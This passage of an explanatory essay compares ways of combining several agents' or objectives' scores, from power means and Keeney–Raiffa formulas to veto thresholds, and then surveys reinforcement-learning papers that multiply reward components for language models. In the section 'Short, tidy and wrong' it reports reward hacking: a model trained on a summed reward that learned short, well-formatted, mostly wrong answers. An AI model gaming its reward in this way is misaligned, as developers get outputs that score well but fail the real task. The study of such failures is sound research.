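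They used p = −5 and gave double weight to a chosen tenth of the people. The resulting models closed 75–86% of the gap in predicting people's preferences between models trained only on guesses and models trained only on correct answers. Ding and colleagues also proved that when p is negative enough and one allocation is uniquely best for the worst-off person, the rule chooses that allocation whatever the weights are, just as Alice's share approached 50 dollars.

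### What a group gives up by leaving p = 0

With every power mean except the product, the ranking can depend on the unit of each sub-agent's scores. At p = 0.5, B beats A by 4.4 to 4. If the third sub-agent doubles all its scores, A rises to 5.2 and B stays at 4.4, so a sub-agent can gain by exaggerating, as it could with an offset. If every sub-agent doubles its scores, all the totals double and the ranking stays the same. The sub-agents therefore need a common unit, but its size doesn't matter as it does with a fixed offset.

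Economic theory gives a reason to choose from this family. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) reports that any rule for combining utilities that meets six standard conditions ranks outcomes the same way as some power mean. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) explain in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* that if everyone's utility has a common unit, a family of rules is available, with one parameter for how much the group dislikes inequality, but if each party's unit is arbitrary, only the weighted product is left.

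They illustrate this with a two-player game, comparing the best outcome with the worst stable one. If we measure outcomes by the sum, the ratio between the two is 3/2, but tripling one player's numbers changes it to 13/8. If we multiply instead, the ratio is 9/4 in both cases.

We can reproduce these figures with a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Cooperation has the largest sum, 6. If we triple the first player's numbers, the sum for cooperation rises to 12, but the sum when only the first player defects rises to 13. Cooperation still has the larger product, 27 compared with 12.

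A group that chooses any p other than 0 also loses the product's guarantee about envy. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* shows that, for every such p, the guarantee can fail even when all the goods are identical. Suppose Alice and Bob share six identical tickets, each worth 100 to her and 1 to him. The product rule gives them three each. At p = 0.5, Alice gets all six, and Bob would still envy her if she lost five.

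### Power means and negative scores

Power means still need scores of zero or more. At p = 0.5, option D (10, −3, −3) requires the square root of −3, which isn't a real number. We could take the root of 3 and put the minus sign back. But then two sub-agents losing 4 each would tie with one losing 16 and the other losing nothing, so the rule would favour putting a loss on one sub-agent instead of sharing it. A separate curve for losses could avoid this.

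*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) uses two families of formulas besides power means, and both can handle negative scores. The Gini family sorts each option's scores from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest score. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are 5 for B, 4 for A, 0.5 for C and −0.4 for D. A has a higher total than B if the weight on the lowest score is more than 0.6.

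The Kolm family, with equal weights and a positive number a, uses

−(1/a) × ln((e^(−au₁) + … + e^(−auₙ)) / n).

Adding the same constant to every score adds that constant to every total, so moving everyone's zero by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but moving only one sub-agent's zero can. With our scores, B beats A if a is below about 0.23, but at a = 0.2, A wins if the third sub-agent lowers all its own scores by 2. The veto can also return in a different form if a is above about 0.27. In that case, no scores from the first two sub-agents, however high, can make up for a zero from the third when A is available. Both families still need a common unit for the scores.

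### The Keeney–Raiffa formula

Decision analysts reached a different solution by asking how to choose between gambles when several things matter. *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, a 1974 paper by Ralph Keeney, gives conditions under which overall utility is either a sum or a particular kind of product, and describes an application to Mexico City's airport that used six criteria. Keeney and Howard Raiffa made the approach standard in a 1976 book. In *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions* (1975), Keeney and Craig Kirkwood extended it from one person's criteria to the members of a group.

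The formula is

1 + K × U = (1 + K × k₁ × u₁) × … × (1 + K × kₙ × uₙ),

where U is the group's utility. Each sub-agent's utility runs from 0 for the worst outcome under consideration to 1 for the best. The constant k₁ is the group's utility when the first sub-agent is at 1 and everyone else is at 0. We choose K so that U is 1 when everyone is at 1.

A sub-agent at zero now contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the product of the other factors unchanged. To apply this to our options, we divide the scores by 10 and set every k at 0.1. K must then satisfy 1 + K = (1 + 0.1K)³, which makes it about 15.4. B's factors are 2.54, 2.54 and 1, so the right-hand side is 6.46 and U is 5.46/15.4, or about 0.35. A's factors are all 1.62, so its U is about 0.21.

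| Each k | K | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.76 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 0.005 | 2,523 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| Approaching 0 | Growing without limit | 0.064 | 0 |

When the k's add up to 1, K is zero and the formula becomes a weighted sum. When they add up to less than 1, K is positive, and a gain for one sub-agent is worth more if the others are doing well. A overtakes B when each k is below about 0.0083. As the k's shrink further, the 1 in each factor becomes negligible and the formula approaches the plain product, which gives A 0.4³ = 0.064 and B zero.

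The formula is closely related to an offset. We can rewrite each factor as

1 + K × k × u = K × k × (1/(K × k) + u),

so with equal k's it ranks options in the same way as adding a constant before multiplying. A k of 0.1 corresponds to adding about 6.5 to our original scores, and a k of 0.005 to adding about 0.8. A and B change places at an offset of about 1.06, as before. The advantage of Keeney and Raiffa's approach is that it offers a way to choose the constant.

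### Choosing the constants

Kirkwood (1972), in *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups*, a report based on a thesis that Keeney supervised, describes how to do this when all the members count equally. The decision-maker compares two prospects that affect only two members. In one, the first member certainly gets the best outcome and the second certainly gets the worst. In the other, both get the best outcome with probability q and otherwise both get the worst. If the decision-maker is indifferent between them at some q, then

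K × k = (1 − 2q)/q.

Someone who is indifferent at q = 50% should use the sum. A q of about 28% corresponds to a k of 0.1, and A beats B if q is below about 8.7%. For the plain product, q would have to be zero. The decision-maker would then accept any chance of success for both, however small, rather than leave one of them at the worst outcome for certain. Few people would go that far, so the question is a good test of whether someone wants a zero veto.

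Kirkwood concedes that people find such questions hard to answer and that the answers can matter a great deal in a large group. He recommends checking whether different values would change the decision.

The decision-maker also has to judge which outcomes are equally bad, and which equally good, for different people. Kirkwood imagines a host who can serve two guests only one hot drink and asks them to rate the choices from 1 to 10. One guest might give a 1 to a drink he would barely accept, while the other reserves 1 to 3 for drinks he would never touch. Careful questions can reduce this ambiguity, but Kirkwood thinks the host must still rely on his own judgement in the end.

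Setting 0 and 1 automatically at the worst and best options on the list is risky because it can make a small difference look enormous. Tofallis gives the example of choosing a school when class sizes range only from 28 to 33. The k's would have to reflect how little that difference matters, and the analyst would have to reconsider them whenever the list changed.

### The assumptions behind the formula

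The formula follows from two assumptions about the decision-maker. The decision-maker ranks gambles that affect only one member as that member would, whatever the others have. And if two outcomes differ only for two members, the decision-maker's ranking of those outcomes doesn't depend on how well off the other members are.

Kirkwood points out that both assumptions leave out some concerns about balance between members. If everyone else is badly off, someone who cares about equality might prefer that the remaining member doesn't do too well. He thinks this matters less in a large group, where one person has little effect on the overall pattern.

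He suggests choosing between the sum and the product form by comparing two coin tosses. The first gives two members either both a good result or both a bad one. The second always gives one member a good result and the other a bad one. Someone who is indifferent between the tosses should add utilities. Preferring the first makes K positive, and preferring the second makes it negative.

The shared coin toss also shows a weakness of the formula. With each k at 0.1, A has a group utility of 0.21. A gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome for everyone, and otherwise the worst, has a group utility of 0.30, so the group takes the gamble. But every member would rather have A, because their expected utility is 0.4 from A and 0.3 from the gamble. Harsanyi's theorem implies that only adding utilities can rule out this kind of conflict. The formula is therefore easier to defend for choices between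 definite outcomes than for gambles that affect everyone at once.

The independence assumptions can also fail when one person weighs several goals. In *Multiobjective Decision Making*, Tamura (1986) gives the example of consumption and a clean environment. When consumption is high, people may hardly mind the first signs of pollution but mind greatly as it nears its worst level, whereas when consumption is low, they may mind each step equally. Tamura describes a more general formula that allows for this, but it requires answers to more questions because preferences about pollution now vary with consumption. Tamura also applies the idea to two decision-makers in conflict.

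Finally, the scale needs limits. With a k of 0.1, a score of −3 gives a harmless factor of 0.54, and D comes last. Below about −6.5, the factor becomes negative and reverses the ranking of outcomes for everyone else. If K is negative, very high scores cause the same reversal. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, by Peter Fishburn and Keeney, shows that if utility has no limit in either direction, addition is the only formula in this family that avoids such reversals.

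### Writing the veto down

A group that wants a veto for some purposes can add up the scores and state the vetoes separately. In *Veto Values in Group Decision Making within MAUT*, Jiménez-Martín, Sabio and Mateos describe a couple buying a home. One partner rejects anything up to 40 square metres, and the other wants more than 60. If the first partner's view has priority, a home of 40 square metres or less gets a total of zero. Between 40 and 60, the second partner's wish only reduces the score for size, so a home of 50 square metres keeps half of its size score.

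The method still multiplies by zero, but only when an option fails a stated threshold, so a member who enters a zero to mean "the weakest of these" doesn't block anything by accident. The other members can see which criterion has a veto, what the threshold is and who set it, and they can object before anyone knows which options it will exclude. The group can also limit who can veto. In Jiménez-Martín and colleagues' worked example, five people set thresholds, but only those set by the three most important people can exclude an option.

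The method's drawback is its sharp cut-off. In an example with seven options and four criteria, each measured from 0 to 100, one option has the highest score on the second criterion, 85, but the method excludes it because its score on the third is exactly at the threshold of 10. A slightly higher score on the third would have kept it in.

Reducing the scores just above a threshold doesn't remove this jump. Suppose price, location, age and size each have a weight of 0.25, and a home gets full marks for the first three. At 40 square metres its total is 0, and at 41 it is at least 0.75, because the reduction affects only the score for size. A plain product would change more gradually near its zero. With a threshold, a small measuring error can decide whether the home gets 0 or at least 0.75, and a seller has a strong reason to get one more square metre counted.

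In our example, the threshold determines whether the third sub-agent can block B. If the group excludes only options that give someone a negative score, it rejects D and chooses B, which has the largest sum. This protects every sub-agent from loss without letting a score of exactly zero rule out an option. If the group requires at least 1 from everyone, only A is left. The third sub-agent would therefore argue for the higher threshold, but would have to do so openly.

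Strict thresholds can also exclude every option, and then all of them tie at zero. The group could relax a threshold or limit the number of vetoes. Jiménez-Martín and colleagues mention Moulin's proportional veto principle, which lets any part of a group reject a number of options proportional to that part's size. With three sub-agents and four options, each could strike out one, and one would always remain. The third sub-agent could still block B, but would then have to rely on the second to strike out D.

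## What has happened when AI systems were trained on multiplied scores?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by having it try many responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called a reward, often combines several others, such as one for a correct answer and one for a tidy format.

Some developers multiply a reward's component scores so that a zero for correctness makes the whole reward zero. If they added the scores instead, a model could make up for a wrong answer by doing well on everything else.

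### Short, tidy and wrong

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems and rewarded each answer with the sum of three scores, each from 0 to 1, for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the model learned to give short, well-formatted answers that were mostly wrong. Its average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The sum allowed gains in format and length to outweigh the loss of accuracy, since those two scores together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2.

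When the scores are added, a correct answer that is short and well formatted still gets 3, while a wrong one that is short and well formatted gets 2. But format and length are easier to learn than mathematics, so the model improved on those first. Once nearly all its answers were short and wrong, it had few correct ones to learn from.

In the full experiments, training on the sum lowered one model's average accuracy on three sets of problems from 55.9% to 37.5%. It raised another model's accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, so adding scores doesn't always reduce accuracy. Yuan and colleagues kept the sum rather than switching to a product, but adjusted its weights during training to favor scores that were low, unstable or no longer improving. The two models then reached 60.7% and 18.6%, although the first did worse on format and length than it had with fixed weights.

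*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, mentions a similar case in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a model exploits a combined reward, Verma advises making the reward depend on correctness.

### When every answer scores zero

When scores are multiplied, a tidy wrong answer gets zero, but so does partial progress. This matters a great deal in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every answer gets the same reward, such as zero, none is above average and the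 model learns nothing from the rewards.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured how often every answer in a group scored zero when the reward was simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of questions for which this happened.

| Model size | Problem set | Before training | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
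| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

Such groups may even make the model lose some of what it had learned about hard questions. GRPO usually includes a penalty that pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself, and this penalty still applies when the rewards have no effect.

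Multiplying several scores makes these groups more common. Suppose an answer has to meet three independent requirements, and the model has a 20% chance of meeting each. It meets all three only 0.8% of the time. In a group of eight answers, all eight products are zero about 94% of the time, while all eight sums are zero only about 0.5% of the time. With products, answers that meet two requirements tie with answers that meet none, just as options B and C did, so the model can't learn from the difference between them.

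Agrawal and colleagues train on correctness alone when at least one answer is correct and at least one is wrong. When all the answers are wrong, they train instead on another model's scores for the individual steps of the reasoning. Compared with GRPO on correctness alone, this raised average accuracy on six sets of problems by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one.

They advise against multiplying the scores for individual steps into one reward. If each of 20 steps scores 0.95, the product is only 0.36, and one mistaken low score can give a correct solution a low reward. On the harder problem sets, they found many correct solutions with low products. They also found that when a model trained directly on combined step scores, those scores rose while the proportion of correct answers stayed flat. Multiplying scores stops a model from trading one against another, but it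 doesn't correct scores that are wrong.

### Rewarding shorter answers

Models trained by reinforcement learning tend to write longer and longer answers without getting much better. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared two ways of preventing this. Let R be the reward for the task and S a length score between 0 and 1 that is higher for shorter answers. Developers usually add the two, with a weight λ on length, so the reward is R + λS. Li and colleagues multiply instead, so it is R × S, with

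S = 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group),

where the positive number α determines how strongly length counts.

If R can only be 0 or 1, a wrong answer gets zero however short it is, and a correct answer gets S. If R is graded, for example when another model rates how helpful an answer is, a low R reduces how much S matters. Raising S by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward when R is 0.9, but only 0.01 when R is 0.1. S never reaches zero, so a bad length score cannot cancel the reward for a correct answer.

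Making λ small does not solve the problem with adding, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and their length scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The rewards are λ times these numbers. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels λ and gives 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Even a tiny bonus for brevity therefore has its full effect whenever all the answers are equally wrong, and the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. Multiplication avoids this because all four rewards are zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

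This helps to explain Li and colleagues' results. Adding a length score made the model worse at the task for every λ they tried, while multiplying let the task reward keep rising. The table compares their full method with three alternatives after 800 training steps. AIME24 and MATH500 are sets of math problems, and tokens are the pieces of words a model writes.

| Method | AIME24 score | AIME24 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
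|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Cutting answers off at a fixed limit | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Small penalty subtracted from correct answers only | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Multiplying by S | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The method that multiplies has the best scores on both sets and uses far fewer tokens than training without a penalty. The method in the third row also leaves wrong answers unpenalised but still lost 11 points on MATH500, so a gate alone isn't enough. Li and colleagues also took care to keep the length penalty from outweighing the benefit of a good answer, so the table doesn't measure the effect of multiplication alone.

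### Faults that can't cancel the reward

A developer may want a veto for wrong answers but not for clumsy ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, give every wrong answer a reward of zero. If the answer is correct, another model labels each step of the reasoning as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The reward is the proportion of useful steps, multiplied by a mild penalty for length and by one factor for each of the four faults:

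1 − λ × (proportion of steps with that fault).

Every λ is below 1, so none of these factors can reach zero. If λ is 0.5 for a fault, that fault can remove at most half of an answer's reward. If λ were 1, a fault that affected every step would cancel the reward.

Like a factor in the Keeney–Raiffa formula, a bounded factor is an offset in another form. If a sub-agent's score u runs from 0 to 1 and its fault is 1 − u, then

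1 − λ(1 − u) = λ × ((1 − λ)/λ + u).

A λ of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as adding 1 to the score before multiplying, and a λ of 0.9 has the same effect as adding 0.11. Suppose we divide the scores of A (4, 4, 4) and B (10, 10, 0) by 10. At a λ of 0.9, B beats A by 0.100 to 0.097. At 0.95, A wins by 0.080 to 0.050, so the choice of λ can decide the winner, just as the choice of offset can.

Training on this reward works only if the model already gets some answers right, since a group of wrong answers still scores all zeros. Liu and colleagues therefore begin with a separate stage for hard problems, in which the model answers a chain of easier questions before the main one. Half of the reward is for the easier questions, and each counts only if the model answered all the earlier ones correctly. The model gets the other half only if every answer is right, including the main one. A model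 that gets the first two of four easier questions right and then fails receives 0.25, while a plain product would give it zero.

They trained the same model on two collections of problems and tested it on four sets of science and mathematics questions.

| Training | Accuracy, first collection | Tokens | Accuracy, second collection | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on final answers only | 55.80% | 6,936 | 53.58% | 8,228 |
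| After the first stage | 65.86% | 6,948 | 62.36% | 6,245 |
| After both stages | 66.35% | 5,815 | 64.79% | 5,994 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first stage, which gives partial credit. The second stage, which uses bounded factors, added 0.5 and 2.4 percentage points, and its main benefit was better and shorter reasoning. These results support giving partial credit when a goal requires several things at once. They don't show that bounded factors work better than a sum, because the table has no version of the second stage that adds the scores together.

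### One score for the user and one for the model

The scores so far describe different qualities of one answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, instead treat a conversation as a game between two parties, the user and the model, and give each party a welfare score. The reward is

√(user's welfare × model's welfare).

Some researchers who train AI systems on multiplied scores want the zero veto because it prevents either side's score from being ignored in training. They also like that improvements for the worse-off side count for more.

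The model uses the same formula to choose a response. It writes out a table of payoffs for the user's and its own possible actions, then selects the pair of actions whose payoffs have the largest geometric mean. In the paper's example, a vague question and a direct answer give both sides 1, while a detailed question and an answer with follow-up suggestions give both sides 3. To reach the higher payoffs, the model first has to ask a clarifying question, which lowers its own payoff from 1 to 0 and makes the product for that step zero. It asks the question only because it compares the outcomes the conversation could lead to.

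Each welfare score is a weighted sum, which weakens the veto because a zero on one part doesn't make the whole score zero. The user's welfare gives a weight of 0.5 to the quality of the answer, 0.2 to its length and 0.3 to how quickly the model finishes reasoning. The model's welfare gives 0.4 to quality, 0.2 to length and 0.4 to setting out the game correctly. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1, and a worthless answer gets 0 for quality and 1 for everything else. The user's welfare is then 0.5, the model's is 0.6, and the reward is √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.55, which is about the same as the ordinary mean. To give quality a veto, Zhu and colleagues would have to multiply it by the other parts before combining the two parties' scores.

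Answer quality rose by 4.9% over the baselines and the combined welfare score by 7.2% on four types of task, including mathematics and writing. On three other question sets, the gains were 7.4% and 10.5%. In a study with human users, satisfaction rose by 11.3%. These figures are for the whole system, including the payoff tables. Multiplication may have contributed little to the gains, because the two welfare scores both include quality and length. They will therefore often rise and fall together, and the geometric mean is then close to the arithmetic mean.

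Zhu and colleagues also show that they can change the model's behaviour without further training by editing its payoff table. Whoever sets these payoffs decides what counts as good for both parties. For example, when users pay by the token, the researchers subtract that cost from the user's payoffs, and the model answers directly instead of asking for clarification.

### Separate curves for gains and losses

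None of these products would work if two of the scores could be negative, and negative rewards do occur. In *SAW* (2026), a model learning to use software tools gets 0 or 1 for format and between −3 and 3 for correctness. If these were multiplied, a completely wrong request would get −3 in the right format but 0 in the wrong one. The model could then avoid the penalty by breaking the format whenever it was unsure. *SAW* instead adds the rewards with changing weights, and uses an offset for rewards that aren't positive.

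Another solution is to transform gains and losses with separate curves and then add the results. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, proposed a "split-function exp-log loss aversion", which replaces each score u with

- ln(u + 1) if u is positive
- 1 − e^(−u) if u is zero or negative.

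A score of zero stays at zero, so it doesn't change the total. For scores of zero or more, adding these logarithms gives the same ranking as adding 1 to each score and multiplying. A therefore narrowly beats B, by 4.83 to 4.80, and C gets 1.39. D (10, −3, −3) gets −35.8, because each loss of 3 subtracts 19.1 points and the two minus signs no longer cancel. The curve also penalises a single loss of 8 more than two losses of 4, subtracting 2,980 points rather than a total of 107.

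Smith and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents moving around small grids. Each agent had one score for performing its task and another for avoiding damage. In BreakableBottles, for example, an agent delivers bottles and can carry two at once, but it may then drop and break one. The researchers compared the split curve with a plain sum and with a method that first tries to keep the damage score above a threshold, then improves performance. The table shows average results over 5,000 rounds of learning, on a separate measure that combines success and damage.

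| Task | Split curve | Threshold | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

During learning, the split curve did better than the threshold on three tasks and far worse on Sokoban, in which the agent can push a box into a corner and never get it out. After learning, the best of the new curves and the threshold performed about equally well. The advantage in BreakableBottles also disappeared when the researchers transformed each reward as it arrived instead of transforming the agent's estimates of its future rewards.

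The curve depends heavily on units. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the damage score in Sokoban by ten, the split curve's result rose from −10.29 to 10.92, slightly better than the threshold's. If we divide all our own options' scores by 10, D rises from −35.8 to just below zero, and B overtakes A, as it did with a larger offset.

The journal version, *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2022), added a comparison with an older method that uses an exponential curve for gains as well as losses. That curve soon flattens, so further gains hardly count. The two methods performed similarly in a simple foraging task. When the researchers added a resource that did not run down while the agent was elsewhere, the split curve led the agent to collect more of it with little loss in the others.

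A similar curve later appeared in language-model training. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took the idea from the Inada conditions in economics. Under these conditions, a starving person values the first slice of bread enormously and each further slice less. The designer sets a threshold for each reward. In the version that worked best, the threshold was zero, gains above it counted as ln(u + 1), and losses below it counted double.

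The two curves are identical for gains but differ greatly for losses. The table shows how far another sub-agent would have to rise from zero to make up for one sub-agent's loss.

| Loss | Gain needed with the split curve | Gain needed with doubled losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 594 | 54 |
| 3 | 194 million | 402 |

The split curve brings back something close to a veto, but one that starts below zero instead of at zero. Doubling losses is less extreme, though it doesn't favour sharing them, since two losses of 4 count the same as one loss of 8.

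Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, on one reward for being helpful and another for being harmless. They applied the curve only to harmlessness and compared the result with a model trained on a plain sum. A larger model judged the answers. With ties excluded, the model trained with the curve won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. There were many ties on harmlessness, and counting each as half a win lowers the 75% to 61%. Without doubling the losses, the model became much less helpful because it more often avoided answering.

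### Comparing sums and products directly

The experiments with curves compare two kinds of sum, and the gains reported by Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues come from systems with several new parts. To find out what multiplication contributes, researchers have to change only the formula.

In *SAIL-RL* (2025), a model that handles images and text gets three scores: whether it was right to reason at length, how good its reasoning was, and whether its answer was correct. The researchers trained it once on the average of these scores and once on their product.

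| Test | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 46.1 | 49.4 |
| LogicVista | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| MMMU | 63.8 | 66.1 |

*Self-Harmony* (2025) reports a smaller difference between multiplying scores and adding them. It weighted the sum so that each part had the same influence as in the product, and kept all other training settings the same. The model trained on the product learned slightly faster at first, but both models ended up about equally good at mathematics.

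These two results are compatible because a product changes in almost the same way as a suitably weighted sum while scores stay near their usual values. Matching the weights therefore removes most of the difference. The difference grows when one score falls towards zero while the others stay high, as when a good answer follows bad reasoning. In Li and colleagues' comparison, wrong answers had a reward of exactly zero, and the sum failed whatever the weight on length.

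Multiplication seems to help in training when every part is necessary and the model succeeds often enough to learn from the result. This is weak evidence about sub-agents with interests of their own, which, unlike a format score, can be harmed, refuse an agreement or lie about their zero points. Nobody in these experiments had to consent, and no researcher measured whether the product shared benefits fairly between people.

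The system with separate scores for the user and the model comes closest, since its users are real people with something to gain. But those users did not report their own utilities or decide what would leave them at zero. The designers calculated the user's welfare from quality, length and speed, and nearly half of the model's welfare score depends on how well it follows the designers' method.
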